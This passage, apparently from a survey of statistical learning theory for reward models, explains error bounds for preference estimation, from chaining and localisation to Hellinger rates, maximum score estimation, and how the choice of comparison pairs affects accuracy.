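The uniform bound shrinks slowly because it is so general. A bound of 8/√n takes 40,000 comparisons to reach 0.04 and 640,000 to reach 0.01. For a correct model with d = 10 features, the normal approximation gives an expected excess loss of about d/(2n), which is 0.0005 at n = 10,000, 160 times smaller than the uniform bound at the same n. The uniform bound is larger because it covers every candidate in the class, although r̂ is usually close to r∗. Localisation later removed much of this difference. A small excess log loss also does not ensure accurate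 rewards, since the loss is nearly flat where preferences are near-certain.

### Covering numbers and chaining

Most classes have no closed form for the best correlation with random signs. A general method goes back to Wald's balls, this time counting them. Measure the distance between two functions by the root mean square of their differences on the sample, and let N(u) be the number of balls of radius u needed to cover the class. If no function has a root mean square above c, then

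Radₙ ≤ u + c √(2 ln N(u)/n).

The first term accounts for the error from replacing each function with the centre of its ball. The second comes from applying Massart's lemma, the random-sign counterpart of the union bound, to the N(u) centres.

A single radius is a compromise, since small balls are accurate but numerous. Chaining, which Richard Dudley developed in 1967 for Gaussian processes, uses many radii together. Cover the class with balls of radius c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on, and connect each function to its nearest centre at every scale. The function is then the sum of a coarse approximation and a series of corrections. There are many possible corrections at the fine scales, but they are small, so their contribution stays limited. Applying Massart's lemma to each scale and adding up gives an integral. In the version that Sonoda and colleagues proved,

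Radₙ ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2,

for any positive ε below c/2. (Here ε is a cutoff radius, not a sign.)

Chaining improves the rate for rich classes. If the reward is an arbitrary function of a single feature with limited slope, ln N(u) grows like 1/u. A single cover then gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. Chaining improves the rate to n^(−1/2), which reduces this to four times the data. If the reward depends on p features and only its slope is limited, ln N(u) grows like u^(−p). For p above 2, the integral diverges at zero, and the best choice of ε gives a rate of n^(−1/p). With ten features, halving the bound would take about a thousand times the data.

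At realistic sample sizes, the constants can outweigh any such gain. For the linear class with ten features, c = 4 and n = 10,000, the chaining bound is 1.25 under a standard estimate of N(u), compared with 0.47 from a single cover and 0.04 from the direct calculation. Chaining removes a logarithmic factor from the single-cover bound, but for this class it would give the smaller bound only at sample sizes beyond any conceivable data set.

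### From the average sample to the one at hand

So far the bound applies to the average over all samples of size n, but a developer has only one sample. The bounded-differences inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, limits how far a single sample is likely to exceed that average. If replacing any one comparison changes a quantity by at most c/n, then the quantity exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/c²). The proof in *RUBRIC* reveals the comparisons one at a time and applies Hoeffding's lemma to each change in the conditional expectation. The comparisons must be independent, but unlike in symmetrisation they don't need to have the same distribution.

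We need the largest value of Gₙ(r∗) − Gₙ(r) over the class. Replacing one comparison can shift the loss at r and the loss at r∗ by up to 4 each, so c = 8. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.098 to the bound, and the excess log loss is below 0.18 with probability at least 95%. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.29.

Published bounds for reward models have the same form but are looser. With the same inputs, the bound by Pukdee and colleagues comes to 0.62, barely better than a coin toss. They bound the excess risk by twice the largest absolute gap, which makes the complexity term 0.16 instead of 0.08, and they use a larger constant in the confidence term. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a bound that comes to 0.27. This bound also covers the case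 where the language model has changed since the comparisons were collected and each comparison is weighted to compensate. The largest weight, W, multiplies the whole bound, so the guarantee is already worse than a coin toss at W = 3.

Sonoda and colleagues verified symmetrisation, the bounded-differences inequality, the linear bounds and the chaining integral in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their work made explicit a condition that textbooks often leave implicit. The maximum over uncountably many functions does not always have a well-defined probability distribution, but it does if a countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to every other parameter and each function's value varies continuously with the parameters. Reward models with real-valued weights normally meet both requirements.

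### Preferences without the Bradley-Terry model

None of these tools requires choice probabilities to follow a particular curve. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert use the VC dimension to estimate an economic agent's preference while assuming very little about how the agent makes mistakes. An experimenter draws pairs of alternatives at random, and the agent picks one from each. The agent's preference is complete and continuous but need not be transitive. The agent chooses the preferred alternative with probability above one half, and this probability may vary from pair to pair in any way.

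The estimate is the preference, within a chosen class, that contradicts the fewest observed choices. This too is an M-estimator, with a loss of 1 for each contradiction. Chambers and colleagues prove that it is consistent under three main conditions:

- The preferences in the class are locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y of which the first is strictly better. This rules out "thick" regions of indifference.
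- The class is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences. Without this, one can find locally strict preferences that fit every observed choice of an error-free subject and yet converge to indifference among all alternatives.
- The random pairs reach every part of the space of alternatives, and exact ties have probability zero.

Consistency holds even when the VC dimension is infinite, but the rate requires it to be finite. A sample of order ln(1/δ)/r(η)² is enough to get within a distance η of the true preference with probability 1 − δ, where r(η) is the smallest drop in the expected share of choices explained when we move from the true preference to one at least η away. If subjects choose almost at random between close alternatives, r(η) is small and the sample has to be large.

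They also give an explicit sample size. For lotteries over three prizes, where the VC dimension is at most 4, with r(η) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 28 million choices. Most of this comes from a constant of 72 in the chaining step. The 1971 inequality requires only about 170,000 choices for the same guarantee.

Chambers and colleagues also work out r(η) for expected-utility preferences over d prizes. They assume that lotteries are drawn uniformly and that the probability of choosing correctly exceeds one half by at least a constant times the k-th power of the utility difference. The sample size is then of order η^(−8(d−1)−4k) ln(1/δ). With three prizes and k = 1, halving η multiplies the sample size by about a million.

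This exponent seems to come mostly from the proof, which counts disagreements only inside two tiny balls of lotteries. Two utility vectors a small angle η apart rank a pair differently whenever the difference between the lotteries falls in the wedge between two hyperplanes, which happens with probability proportional to η. Within the wedge, utility differences are typically of order η too. So r(η) is of order η^(1+k) and the sample size is of order η^(−2(1+k)). For k = 1, halving η would take 16 times the data, whatever the number of prizes.

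Without the Bradley-Terry model, the estimate gives an ordering but no choice probabilities. It is also harder to compute, because the number of contradictions jumps as the weights change, whereas the log loss of a linear reward is smooth and convex.

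## Faster rates from the neighbourhood of the best model, 1990 to 2005

Localisation narrows the gap between the uniform bound and the normal approximation by bounding the empirical process only near r∗. The process is much smaller there because nearby models make almost the same errors on the same comparisons.

For the two items with a true winning probability of 0.70 and a fitted one of 0.73, the standard deviation of the loss across comparisons is 0.39 under the true model and 0.46 under the fitted model. But the fitted model's loss minus the true model's is −0.042 when the first item wins and 0.105 when it loses, so the standard deviation of this difference is only 0.068.

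Fast rates depend on a link between this variance and the excess risk, as Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, explain. For the log loss the link has a short proof. Let g be a candidate's loss on one comparison minus the loss of r∗. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, exp(−g) is the candidate's probability for the observed choice divided by the true probability, and its expected value is exactly 1. The excess risk E[g] therefore equals E[g + exp(−g) − 1]. When R = 4, g lies between −4 and 4, and on that range g + exp(−g) − 1 is at least g²/5.3. Hence

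E[g²] ≤ 5.3 × (L(r) − L(r∗)).

In the two-item example, the variance is 0.0046, about twice the excess risk of 0.0022. The factor of 5.3 grows only in proportion to R, whereas κ grows exponentially.

A bound on the excess risk thus limits how far r̂ can be from r∗, and the process is smaller within that neighbourhood, which gives a better bound. Suppose, with all constants set to 1, that the process moves by at most √(du/n) among candidates whose squared distance from r∗ is at most u. If d = 10, n = 10,000 and u starts at 64, which covers every candidate when R = 4, the first bound is 0.25. Using 0.25 as the new u gives 0.016, and further rounds give 0.0040, 0.0020 and so on towards d/n = 0.001.

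### The rate theorem

Aad van der Vaart and Jon Wellner's 1996 book *Weak Convergence and Empirical Processes* has a theorem that goes straight to the end of this sequence. Van der Vaart (2009), in *Entropy Methods in Statistics*, states it for any M-estimator and any distance that meet two conditions:

- The excess risk grows at least quadratically, so that L(r) − L(r∗) ≥ cs² for every candidate r at distance s from r∗.
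- Among candidates within distance s, the expected largest value of √n |Gₙ(r) − Gₙ(r∗)| is at most φ(s). (This φ has nothing to do with the features φ(x, y).) The function must grow more slowly than s², in the sense that φ(s)/s^α decreases for some α below 2.

The distance from r̂ to r∗ is then of order sₙ, where sₙ solves

φ(sₙ) = √n sₙ².

If we divide both sides by √n, the left side is roughly how much a candidate at distance sₙ can gain by luck, and the right side is that candidate's true disadvantage. At larger distances, the disadvantage grows faster than the possible gain from luck.

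The proof cuts the class into shells around r∗, a technique known as peeling. *Testing the order of a model* credits the original idea to Huber. A single bound for all distant candidates would be too loose, because it would compare the large fluctuations at the far edge of the class with the small disadvantage at the near edge. In the lecture notes *Rates of convergence of M-estimators*, the radius therefore doubles from each shell to the next, so shell j holds the candidates at distances between 2^(j−1)sₙ and 2^j sₙ.

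For r̂ to land in shell j, some candidate there must have an empirical risk no higher than that of r∗, even though its population risk is higher by at least c4^(j−1)sₙ². The process must make up that difference. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

φ(2^j sₙ) / (√n c 4^(j−1) sₙ²) ≤ (4/c) 2^(−j(2−α)).

The last step uses φ(2^j sₙ) ≤ 2^(jα) φ(sₙ) and the equation for sₙ. These probabilities form a geometric series, so their sum beyond any large multiple of sₙ is small. With c = 1 and α = 1, the chance that r̂ lies farther than 128sₙ from r∗ is at most 3%. Markov's inequality makes this bound loose. Later proofs use an inequality that Michel Talagrand published in 1996, which gives a bound that falls exponentially. It resembles the bounded-differences inequality but accounts for the variance, so it benefits from localisation.

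If the two conditions hold for every candidate, the theorem applies at every sample size. If they hold only near r∗, one first has to show that r̂ eventually gets that close to r∗, which follows from Wald's argument.

### Rates for parameters and for smooth functions

For a linear reward with d features, rescale the features so that the feature differences zᵢ have uncorrelated components with mean square 1. A candidate at distance s then has weights w∗ + v with v of length s, where the distance is the root mean square error in reward differences. As in the uniform bound, the best v points along the signed sum Σεᵢzᵢ, whose expected squared length is now dn. So φ(s) is of order √d·s, and the equation √d·s = √n·s² gives

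s² = d/n.

With ten features, the squared error is of order 0.001 at n = 10,000, and halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. However, the formula counts every feature in full. For the reward with 12,288 features and 8,000 comparisons, d/n is 1.5, which is too large to be useful. The uniform bound of 0.09 still applies because it depends on the size of the weights.

For smooth functions, the rate depends on the number of functions the class contains at each scale. Call a function β-smooth if its derivatives up to order β are bounded; β = 1 means a limited slope. Van der Vaart gives the logarithm of the covering number of such functions of d features as at most a constant times u^(−d/β). Chaining over the neighbourhood, from scale 0 up to s, gives

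φ(s) = ∫ u^(−d/(2β)) du, which is of order s^(1 − d/(2β)) when d < 2β.

The rate equation then has the solution

s² = n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

For β = 1 and a million comparisons, one feature gives a squared error of 0.0001, up to a constant. With 20 features the same formula gives 0.28, and halving that would take 2,048 times as much data. The rate depends only on the ratio d/β, so a function of 20 features would need 20 bounded derivatives to match the one-feature rate. When d is 2β or more, the formula still gives the best rate any method can achieve, but the integral diverges and the theorem no longer guarantees that rate for the fitted model.

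### Maximum likelihood and Hellinger distance

Reward differences are an awkward measure of distance for maximum likelihood. An undefeated item's estimated reward is infinite, and so is the excess log loss. Yet if the item's true winning probability is 90%, the model has merely put it at 100% instead. Hellinger distance measures that kind of error. For two models that give the first item winning probabilities p and q, its square is

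h² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²,

averaged over the compared pairs when there are many. It never exceeds 2. For the undefeated item it is 0.10.

Hellinger distance works for likelihoods because of what happens to the square root of a likelihood ratio. On one comparison, the expected square root of the candidate's probability divided by the true one is 1 − h²/2. The comparisons are independent, so these factors multiply, and Markov's inequality gives

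P(the candidate's likelihood is at least that of the truth) ≤ (1 − h²/2)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nh²/2).

This needs no bound on the rewards. For winning probabilities of 0.70 and 0.73, h² is 0.0011. The inequality is almost uninformative after 100 comparisons, but after 10,000 it shows that the chance of 0.73 having the higher likelihood is at most 0.4%.

In the mid-1990s statisticians extended this calculation from one rival to a whole class. Wong and Shen (1995) used such an extension to derive rates of convergence in *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLES*. They considered all candidates at Hellinger distance ε or more from the truth and proved that, except with exponentially small probability, even the largest of their likelihood ratios is exponentially small, with an exponent proportional to nε². This holds whenever ε exceeds a value that depends on the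 size of the class.

They measured that size with brackets. A bracket consists of a lower function, an upper function and every function between them. Its width is the Hellinger distance between the lower and upper functions, and the bracketing number is the number of brackets of a given width needed to contain the class. If a bracket covers winning probabilities between 0.70 and 0.71, its upper function assigns 0.71 to a win and 0.30 to a loss. These add up to 1.01, so the upper function isn't a probability distribution, but its likelihood is at least as high as that of every candidate in the bracket on any data.

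An ordinary ball doesn't have this property, because two models can be close on average and still give very different probabilities to a rare outcome. A single such outcome can change the likelihood by a large factor. The upper function of a bracket takes the place of the lowest loss in Wald's proof, and the bracket's width limits the error from this substitution.

Chaining over brackets leads to a condition of the same form as before. If N(u) is the number of brackets of width u, then the Hellinger distance from the maximum likelihood estimate to the truth is of order sₙ when

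∫ √(ln N(u)) du ≤ √n sₙ², with u running from 0 to sₙ.

The remaining difficulty is that the log loss has no upper limit. Van der Vaart avoids it by comparing the truth p₀ with the average of p₀ and the candidate p. The quantity log((p + p₀)/(2p₀)) is never below −0.69, even if the candidate assigns zero probability to something that happened. Because the logarithm is concave, the fitted model still scores at least as well as the truth on this modified criterion, so the basic inequality holds.

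Van de Geer's *Hellinger-Consistency of Certain Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (1993) uses empirical processes to prove convergence in Hellinger distance. Its examples include smooth densities and decreasing densities, and the convexity of the class is important in most of them. Her 2000 book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* treats least squares and maximum likelihood with the same tools.

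A small Hellinger distance means that the choice probabilities are accurate, but the rewards may still be inaccurate. Raising a winning probability from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the reward difference by 2.3, yet h² between the two distributions is only 0.005. The same change in reward difference from an even contest gives an h² of 0.23. For small errors, h² is about a quarter of the slope of σ times the squared error in the reward difference, so converting h² into a squared reward error can multiply it by as much as 4κ. For R = 4, κ is 57 and the factor is 226.

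### When the class is too large

For β-smooth functions with d ≥ 2β, the integral from 0 diverges. The proof can start it at a small multiple of s² instead, because finer brackets make no difference to the result. For d above 2β, the condition then yields only s² = n^(−β/d). For limited slopes this is n^(−1/d), the same rate that the uniform bound gave. Localisation has gained nothing. With a million comparisons, β = 1 and constants set to 1, the squared errors are:

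| Features | Best attainable | Guaranteed when fitting over the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

For some classes, the gap between the last two columns is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Birgé and Massart (1998), in *Minimum contrast estimators on sieves*, recall their surprising 1993 result that maximum likelihood can miss the best rate even when all likelihood ratios are bounded. This happens when the class is too large for the empirical process to converge to a Gaussian limit (that is, when it isn't a Donsker class).

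Fine ripples seem to be the cause. In a class with limited slope, a function can have ripples of height about n^(−1/d), each just wide enough to fit the outcome of a single comparison. They lower the empirical risk by an amount of order n^(−1/d) and barely raise the population risk. If the true reward already climbs at the maximum slope, adding ripples would exceed the slope limit, but a flatter and worse function can still have them. Empirical risk minimization may then select the flatter function, because its ripples can offset an excess risk of up to order n^(−1/d).

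One remedy is a sieve, a smaller class of functions that grows with the sample. A sieve with D parameters can approximate a β-smooth function of d features to a squared error of about D^(−2β/d), and estimating the parameters from n comparisons adds about D/n. The two errors balance at D = n^(d/(2β + d)), which gives the best attainable rate. With a million comparisons and β = 1, D is 100 for one feature and about 285,000 for 20. Shen and Wong (1994), in *Convergence Rate of Sieve Estimates*, found that optimising over too large a space may miss the best rate, and that sieves typically avoid this.

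Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé reached the best rate with a different estimator, which replaces the class with a finite set of centres and tests every pair of centres that are far enough apart against each other. For each centre, it finds the most distant rival that beats it, then picks the centre for which this distance is smallest. Van der Vaart compares the two conditions and notes that this estimator requires only ln N(s) ≤ ns², with no integral. The estimator is of purely theoretical interest, since it would need roughly exp(285,000) centres for 20 features and a million comparisons.

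### Local Rademacher complexity

Entropy calculations require knowing the class well, and often the distribution of the data too. Bartlett and colleagues instead localised the Rademacher complexity, which one can estimate from the sample. They point out that the complexity of a whole class cannot give a rate better than 1/√n.

Their method restricts the complexity to loss differences of small variance. Suppose the variance of each loss difference is at most T, some measure of its squared distance from zero, and T is at most C times the excess risk. Let ψ(u) be an upper bound on C times the Rademacher complexity of the loss differences with T ≤ u. If ψ(u) never decreases and ψ(u)/√u never increases, there is exactly one positive u₀ with ψ(u₀) = u₀. This fixed point does the job of the rate equation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

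L(r̂) − L(r∗) ≤ 704u₀/C + (11H + 26C) ln(1/δ)/n,

where H is the width of the range of the loss differences.

To apply this to the linear reward, let T be the mean squared error in reward differences. The curvature of the log loss then gives C = 2κ, or 113 for R = 4. With ψ(u) = C√(du/n), the fixed point is C²d/n and the main term is 704Cd/n. With ten features and 10,000 comparisons, the whole bound is 81, although the log loss has a range of only 4. The high-probability version of the uniform bound was 0.18 at this sample size. The local bound shrinks faster, but it becomes smaller than the uniform one only at about two billion comparisons.

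A second version of the theorem reduces the constant 704 to 6 and the constant 26 to 5, provided the class also includes scaled-down copies of every loss difference. If those copies did not increase the complexity, the crossover would come at about 240,000 comparisons. So for most preference datasets, the local theorem is useful for estimating how fast the error shrinks, but not how large it is.

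It does improve on d/n as a description of what makes a linear class large. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the feature differences' second-moment matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. With weights of length at most B, the local complexity is at most

√((2/n) Σⱼ min(u, 4B²λⱼ)).

A direction in which the data vary a lot contributes u, like a full parameter, while each of the other directions contributes only its small eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues λⱼ fall like 1/j², the fixed point shrinks like n^(−2/3) however many features there are. This rate is faster than the uniform rate and still holds when d exceeds n. Bartlett and colleagues use the same idea for kernel methods and compute the complexity term from the eigenvalues of a matrix of the observed data.

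Earlier data-based bounds did not apply to preference data. Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko had computed a decreasing sequence of bounds, much like the one from 0.25 down to 0.001, but they assumed that some function in the class has zero loss, and no reward function does when judges disagree. Working with loss differences removes this assumption, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the fixed point computed from the data is within a constant factor of the true one. Researchers have since proposed subtler definitions of local complexity, but in his *Rejoinder* (2007) Koltchinskii considered the fixed-point version much more practical.

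### Maximum score and the cube-root rate

The log loss has a fast rate partly because it is smooth, so a small change in the weights changes the loss on every comparison only slightly. In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed an estimator without this smoothness. Suppose a person chooses y over y′ whenever the reward difference plus random noise is at least zero. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the noise follows a logistic distribution. Manski assumed only that its median is zero, so the better response wins more than half the time. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) notes that the noise may even depend on the compared responses in an unknown way.

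Manski's maximum score estimator picks the weights that correctly predict the largest number of observed choices. Chambers and colleagues' estimator, which minimises the number of contradicted choices, extends this criterion to general preferences. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data determine the direction of the weights but not the size of the rewards.

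Now rotate the weights by a small angle s. The predictions change only for pairs whose feature difference falls in the wedge between the old and new boundaries, which has a probability proportional to s. On those pairs the score changes by a full point. The variance of the change is therefore of order s, where the log loss would give s², and φ(s) is of order √s. The excess risk is still quadratic, because pairs in the wedge are near-ties and mispredicting a near-tie costs little on average. The rate equation becomes √s = √n s², so

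s = n^(−1/3).

Suppose the feature differences point in random directions in a plane and the largest true reward difference is 2. Rotating the weights by s radians lowers the expected share of correct predictions by s²/(2π), while the variance of the change in score is about s/π per comparison. For s = 0.1, about 6 degrees, the expected drop equals one standard deviation of the sampling noise at about 12,600 comparisons. Half that angle takes eight times as many, about 100,000. With log loss and a correct Bradley-Terry model, meeting the same standard takes about 1,000 comparisons for the first angle and 4,000 for the second.

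Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, derived the limiting distribution of the estimator. They magnified the neighbourhood of the true weights by n^(1/3) and the empirical process by n^(2/3), and showed that the limit is a Gaussian process with a quadratic downward drift. The rescaled error converges in distribution to the point where this process reaches its maximum. Their conditions, as listed in *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016), include a smooth density for the features, so that the wedge has probability of order s. The same limit theory covers other estimators with jumps or kinks, such as the centre of the shortest interval that contains half the data.

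The limiting distribution isn't normal, and it depends on how the noise behaves exactly at the boundary, so it is hard to use for confidence intervals. The usual bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data to see how much the estimate varies, is not valid here either. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) attributes both the slow rate and the complicated limit to maximising a step function. Joel Horowitz had already addressed this in 1992 by replacing the step with a smooth curve. If the noise distribution has smoothness m, the best possible rate is n^(−m/(2m+1)), which is n^(−2/5) for m = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) as m grows.

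The logistic loss recovers the right direction at the n^(−1/2) rate under further conditions, even when the noise isn't logistic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, assume that the choice probability depends only on the true reward difference T, and that for any weights w the average of w·z among comparisons with the same T is a multiple of T. Replacing w·z with that average never lowers the expected logistic score, because the score is concave, so the best weights are a multiple of the true ones. Normally distributed feature differences with mean zero satisfy the second assumption. Features from a language model may not, and checking is difficult because the assumption concerns the direction of the true weights, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

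## How the choice of pairs affects the error, 2012 to 2017

Someone who can collect 1,900 comparisons among 20 items could compare each of the 190 pairs ten times. They could also compare one item a hundred times with each of the other 19, or arrange the items in a line and compare only neighbours. Simons and Yao's theorem covers only the first plan, and only as the number of items tends to infinity. From 2012 on, researchers derived error bounds that hold for a finite number of comparisons and depend explicitly on which pairs are compared.

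A comparison graph represents the choice of pairs, with a point for each item and an edge between any two items that judges compare. If the graph has two unconnected parts, no amount of data on those pairs can place the items in one part relative to those in the other.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) estimates item strengths from a random walk on the comparison graph. At each step, the walk selects each opponent of the current item with the same fixed probability, then moves to the selected opponent with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. An item's estimated strength is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it. If the win shares equal the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, this gives the true strengths, because the traffic from i to j is then proportional to sᵢ × sⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), which is the same in both directions.

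Let d be the number of items, since each item now counts as one feature. Negahban and colleagues proved that if the pairs are random and the strengths are not too unequal, slightly more than a constant times d log d comparisons are enough to make the relative error small. Fewer are not enough, because some items would probably never be compared. With 1,000 items, a random selection of fewer than about 3,500 of the 499,500 pairs usually leaves out at least one item.

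Items with few comparisons can still get very inaccurate scores. P. J. Jones finished fourth in his only race of NASCAR's 2002 season, and the random-walk estimate ranked him first of 83 drivers. He fell to 11th when Negahban and colleagues smoothed the win rates towards one half.

### A bound from gradient noise and curvature

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed maximum likelihood on any connected graph. Write zᵢ for comparison i's vector of +1, −1 and zeros, as in the sandwich formula. The Laplacian of the comparison graph is the matrix

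Λ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

If v is the error in a list of scores, then v·Λv is the average of (v·zᵢ)², the mean squared error in reward differences over the comparisons in the data.

The proof takes three steps. Let w∗ be the true scores, ŵ the estimate and Δ = ŵ − w∗, and let g be the gradient of the empirical risk at w∗. The second derivative of the log loss in the reward difference is the slope of σ, which is at least 1/κ as long as all reward differences stay within R. Therefore

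Lₙ(ŵ) − Lₙ(w∗) ≥ g·Δ + Δ·ΛΔ/(2κ).

The left-hand side cannot be positive, because ŵ minimises the empirical risk. So Δ·ΛΔ is at most −2κ g·Δ.

Next, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the size of g·Δ by √(g·Λ⁺g) × √(Δ·ΛΔ). Here Λ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Λ in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all scores. Dividing by √(Δ·ΛΔ) and squaring gives

Δ·ΛΔ ≤ 4κ² g·Λ⁺g.

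What remains is the noise in the gradient. It is an average of n independent terms, each equal to zᵢ times the difference between a predicted probability and an observed outcome. That difference has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected value of g·Λ⁺g is at most (d − 1)/(4n), and

E[Δ·ΛΔ] ≤ κ²(d − 1)/n.

This proof needs no chaining or peeling, because the noise enters only through one random vector. It also works if the zᵢ are differences between any other features. Shah and colleagues prove a version that also covers Thurstone's model, and they show that the chance of the error exceeding a constant multiple of the bound falls exponentially.

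The constant makes the bound loose. For R = 4, 20 items and 1,900 comparisons, the bound is 32, while the large-sample formula gives 0.04 if the items are equally strong. Most of the excess comes from κ = 57, which is squared in the bound because the proof uses the worst-case curvature twice. When the model is right, the large-sample variance has at most one factor of κ.

Shah and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows R and uses it to limit the estimated scores. This keeps the scores of undefeated items finite, but few analysts know R in practice. However, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any method grows without bound as the allowed range of scores grows, so a worst-case guarantee requires some limit on the true scores.

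### A complete graph, a star and a path

The bound on E[Δ·ΛΔ] is the same for every connected graph, but it concerns only the pairs that judges compared. An error in individual scores, or in the difference between two items that never met, can be much larger. Since Δ·ΛΔ is at least λ₂‖Δ‖², where λ₂ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Λ, Shah and colleagues obtain

E‖Δ‖² ≤ κ²(d − 1)/(λ₂n).

A small λ₂ means that the scores can change a lot in some direction while the differences between compared items barely change. The three plans from the beginning of this section correspond to a complete graph, a star and a path. For 20 items, with comparisons spread evenly over the edges:

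| Graph | λ₂ | Data needed, judged by λ₂ | Trace of Λ⁺ | Data needed, judged by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.105 | 1 | 180.5 | 1 |
| Star | 0.053 | 2 | 343 | 1.9 |
| Path | 0.0013 | 81 | 1,263.5 | 7 |

The trace of Λ⁺, which is the sum of 1/λ over all 19 non-zero eigenvalues, gives the more accurate answer. For equally strong items, the sandwich formula gives the scores a covariance of 4Λ⁺/n, so the total squared error is 4 times the trace divided by n. With 1,900 comparisons, the average squared error per item is 0.019 for the complete graph and 0.133 for the path.

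The eigenvalue bound is so loose for the path because it treats all 19 directions as if they were as bad as the worst one. In the worst direction, the scores change slowly from one end of the path to the other, and 1/λ is 772. It is 194 and 87 in the next two directions, and below 9.5 in nine of the 19. The bound replaces the trace with 19 times 772, which is almost 12 times its actual value. In the complete graph, 1/λ is 9.5 in every direction, so the same step doesn't loosen the bound.

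We can also derive the factor of seven without eigenvalues. On the path, each pair of neighbours is compared 100 times, so their estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.2. In the complete graph, every pair has this same standard error, because each pair is compared only ten times but indirect comparisons through other items add information. The estimated difference between the two ends of the path is a sum of 19 independent estimates, so its standard error is 0.87. Averaged over all pairs, the squared error on the path is 7 times that of the complete graph. For d items the ratio is (d + 1)/3, so a path of 1,000 items would need about 334 times the data to match the complete graph's error.

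With unequal items, the total squared error in large samples is between 4/n and κ/n times the trace. Hajek, Oh and Xu had already shown in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) that no unbiased estimator can have an error below the lower value for every list of scores. Their upper bound for maximum likelihood depended on λ₂, which left a gap between their upper and lower bounds for graphs such as the path. They suspected that a lower bound based on the trace also holds for biased estimators, but had no proof.

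Shah and colleagues proved that the trace gives the right rate when judges report a numerical difference with normally distributed noise, and conjectured the same for choices. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama came close to settling the conjecture in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019). They treated each edge of the graph as a resistor, so the resistance between two items adds up along a path and falls when there are parallel paths. The sum of these resistances over all pairs of items is d times the trace of the pseudo-inverse of the graph's Laplacian. They constructed an estimator whose relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance once each pair has enough comparisons, and proved that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

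### Choosing the pairs

The eigenvalues of Λ add up to 2 because each comparison involves two items. The sum of their inverses is smallest when they are all equal, so the complete graph is the best plan when the items are equally strong. Shah and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order d²/n on the worst-case total squared error, which holds for any method and any graph. To prove it, they construct many score lists that are far apart but produce choices so similar that n comparisons cannot reliably distinguish them.

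Many sparser graphs come within a constant factor of this limit. The star's error is at most about twice that of the complete graph, however many items there are. Expanders, which have only a few edges per item but no bottlenecks, also have an error of the same order as the complete graph's. By contrast, two complete groups of ten items joined by a single edge need 3.9 times as much data as the complete graph for the same error, because only one comparison in 91 links the groups. An organiser could reduce the amount of data needed by repeating that comparison more often.

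Shah and colleagues tested five graphs on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where workers compared circles by area, people by age and pairs of cities by distance. Broadly as predicted, the complete graph gave the smallest errors and the path the largest. In a separate experiment, they asked some workers to compare items and others to give numerical answers. For circles, comparisons were wrong 6% of the time, while numerical answers put them in the wrong order 17% of the time. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. The error shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer, so the better choice depends on the noise in each kind and the range of the scores, but not on the number of items or answers. Comparisons are not the better choice if they are only slightly less noisy. When workers counted spelling mistakes, comparisons were wrong 40% of the time and numerical answers 42%,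 but both gave about equally accurate scores.

Judges can also rank several items at once. Hajek and colleagues' lower bound covers this case under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. For nearly equal items, their formula implies that a ranking of four items is worth 3.8 separate comparisons, although it contains six pairs. A ranking of nine items contains 36 pairs but is worth only about 12 separate comparisons.

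### When only transitivity holds

The star does well because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose the central item beats A 60% of the time and B 80% of the time. A's odds against the central item are then 2 to 3 and B's are 1 to 4, so under the model A's odds against B are 8 to 3. A would therefore beat B about 73% of the time, even if the two are never compared.

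Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, examined what remains of this under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity. Under this assumption, the items have a true order, and if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The items need not have scores. In the example, A must still rank above B because the centre beats A less often than it beats B, but A's chance of beating B could be anything from 50% to 80%. If the centre beats both 75% of the time, even their order is unknown.

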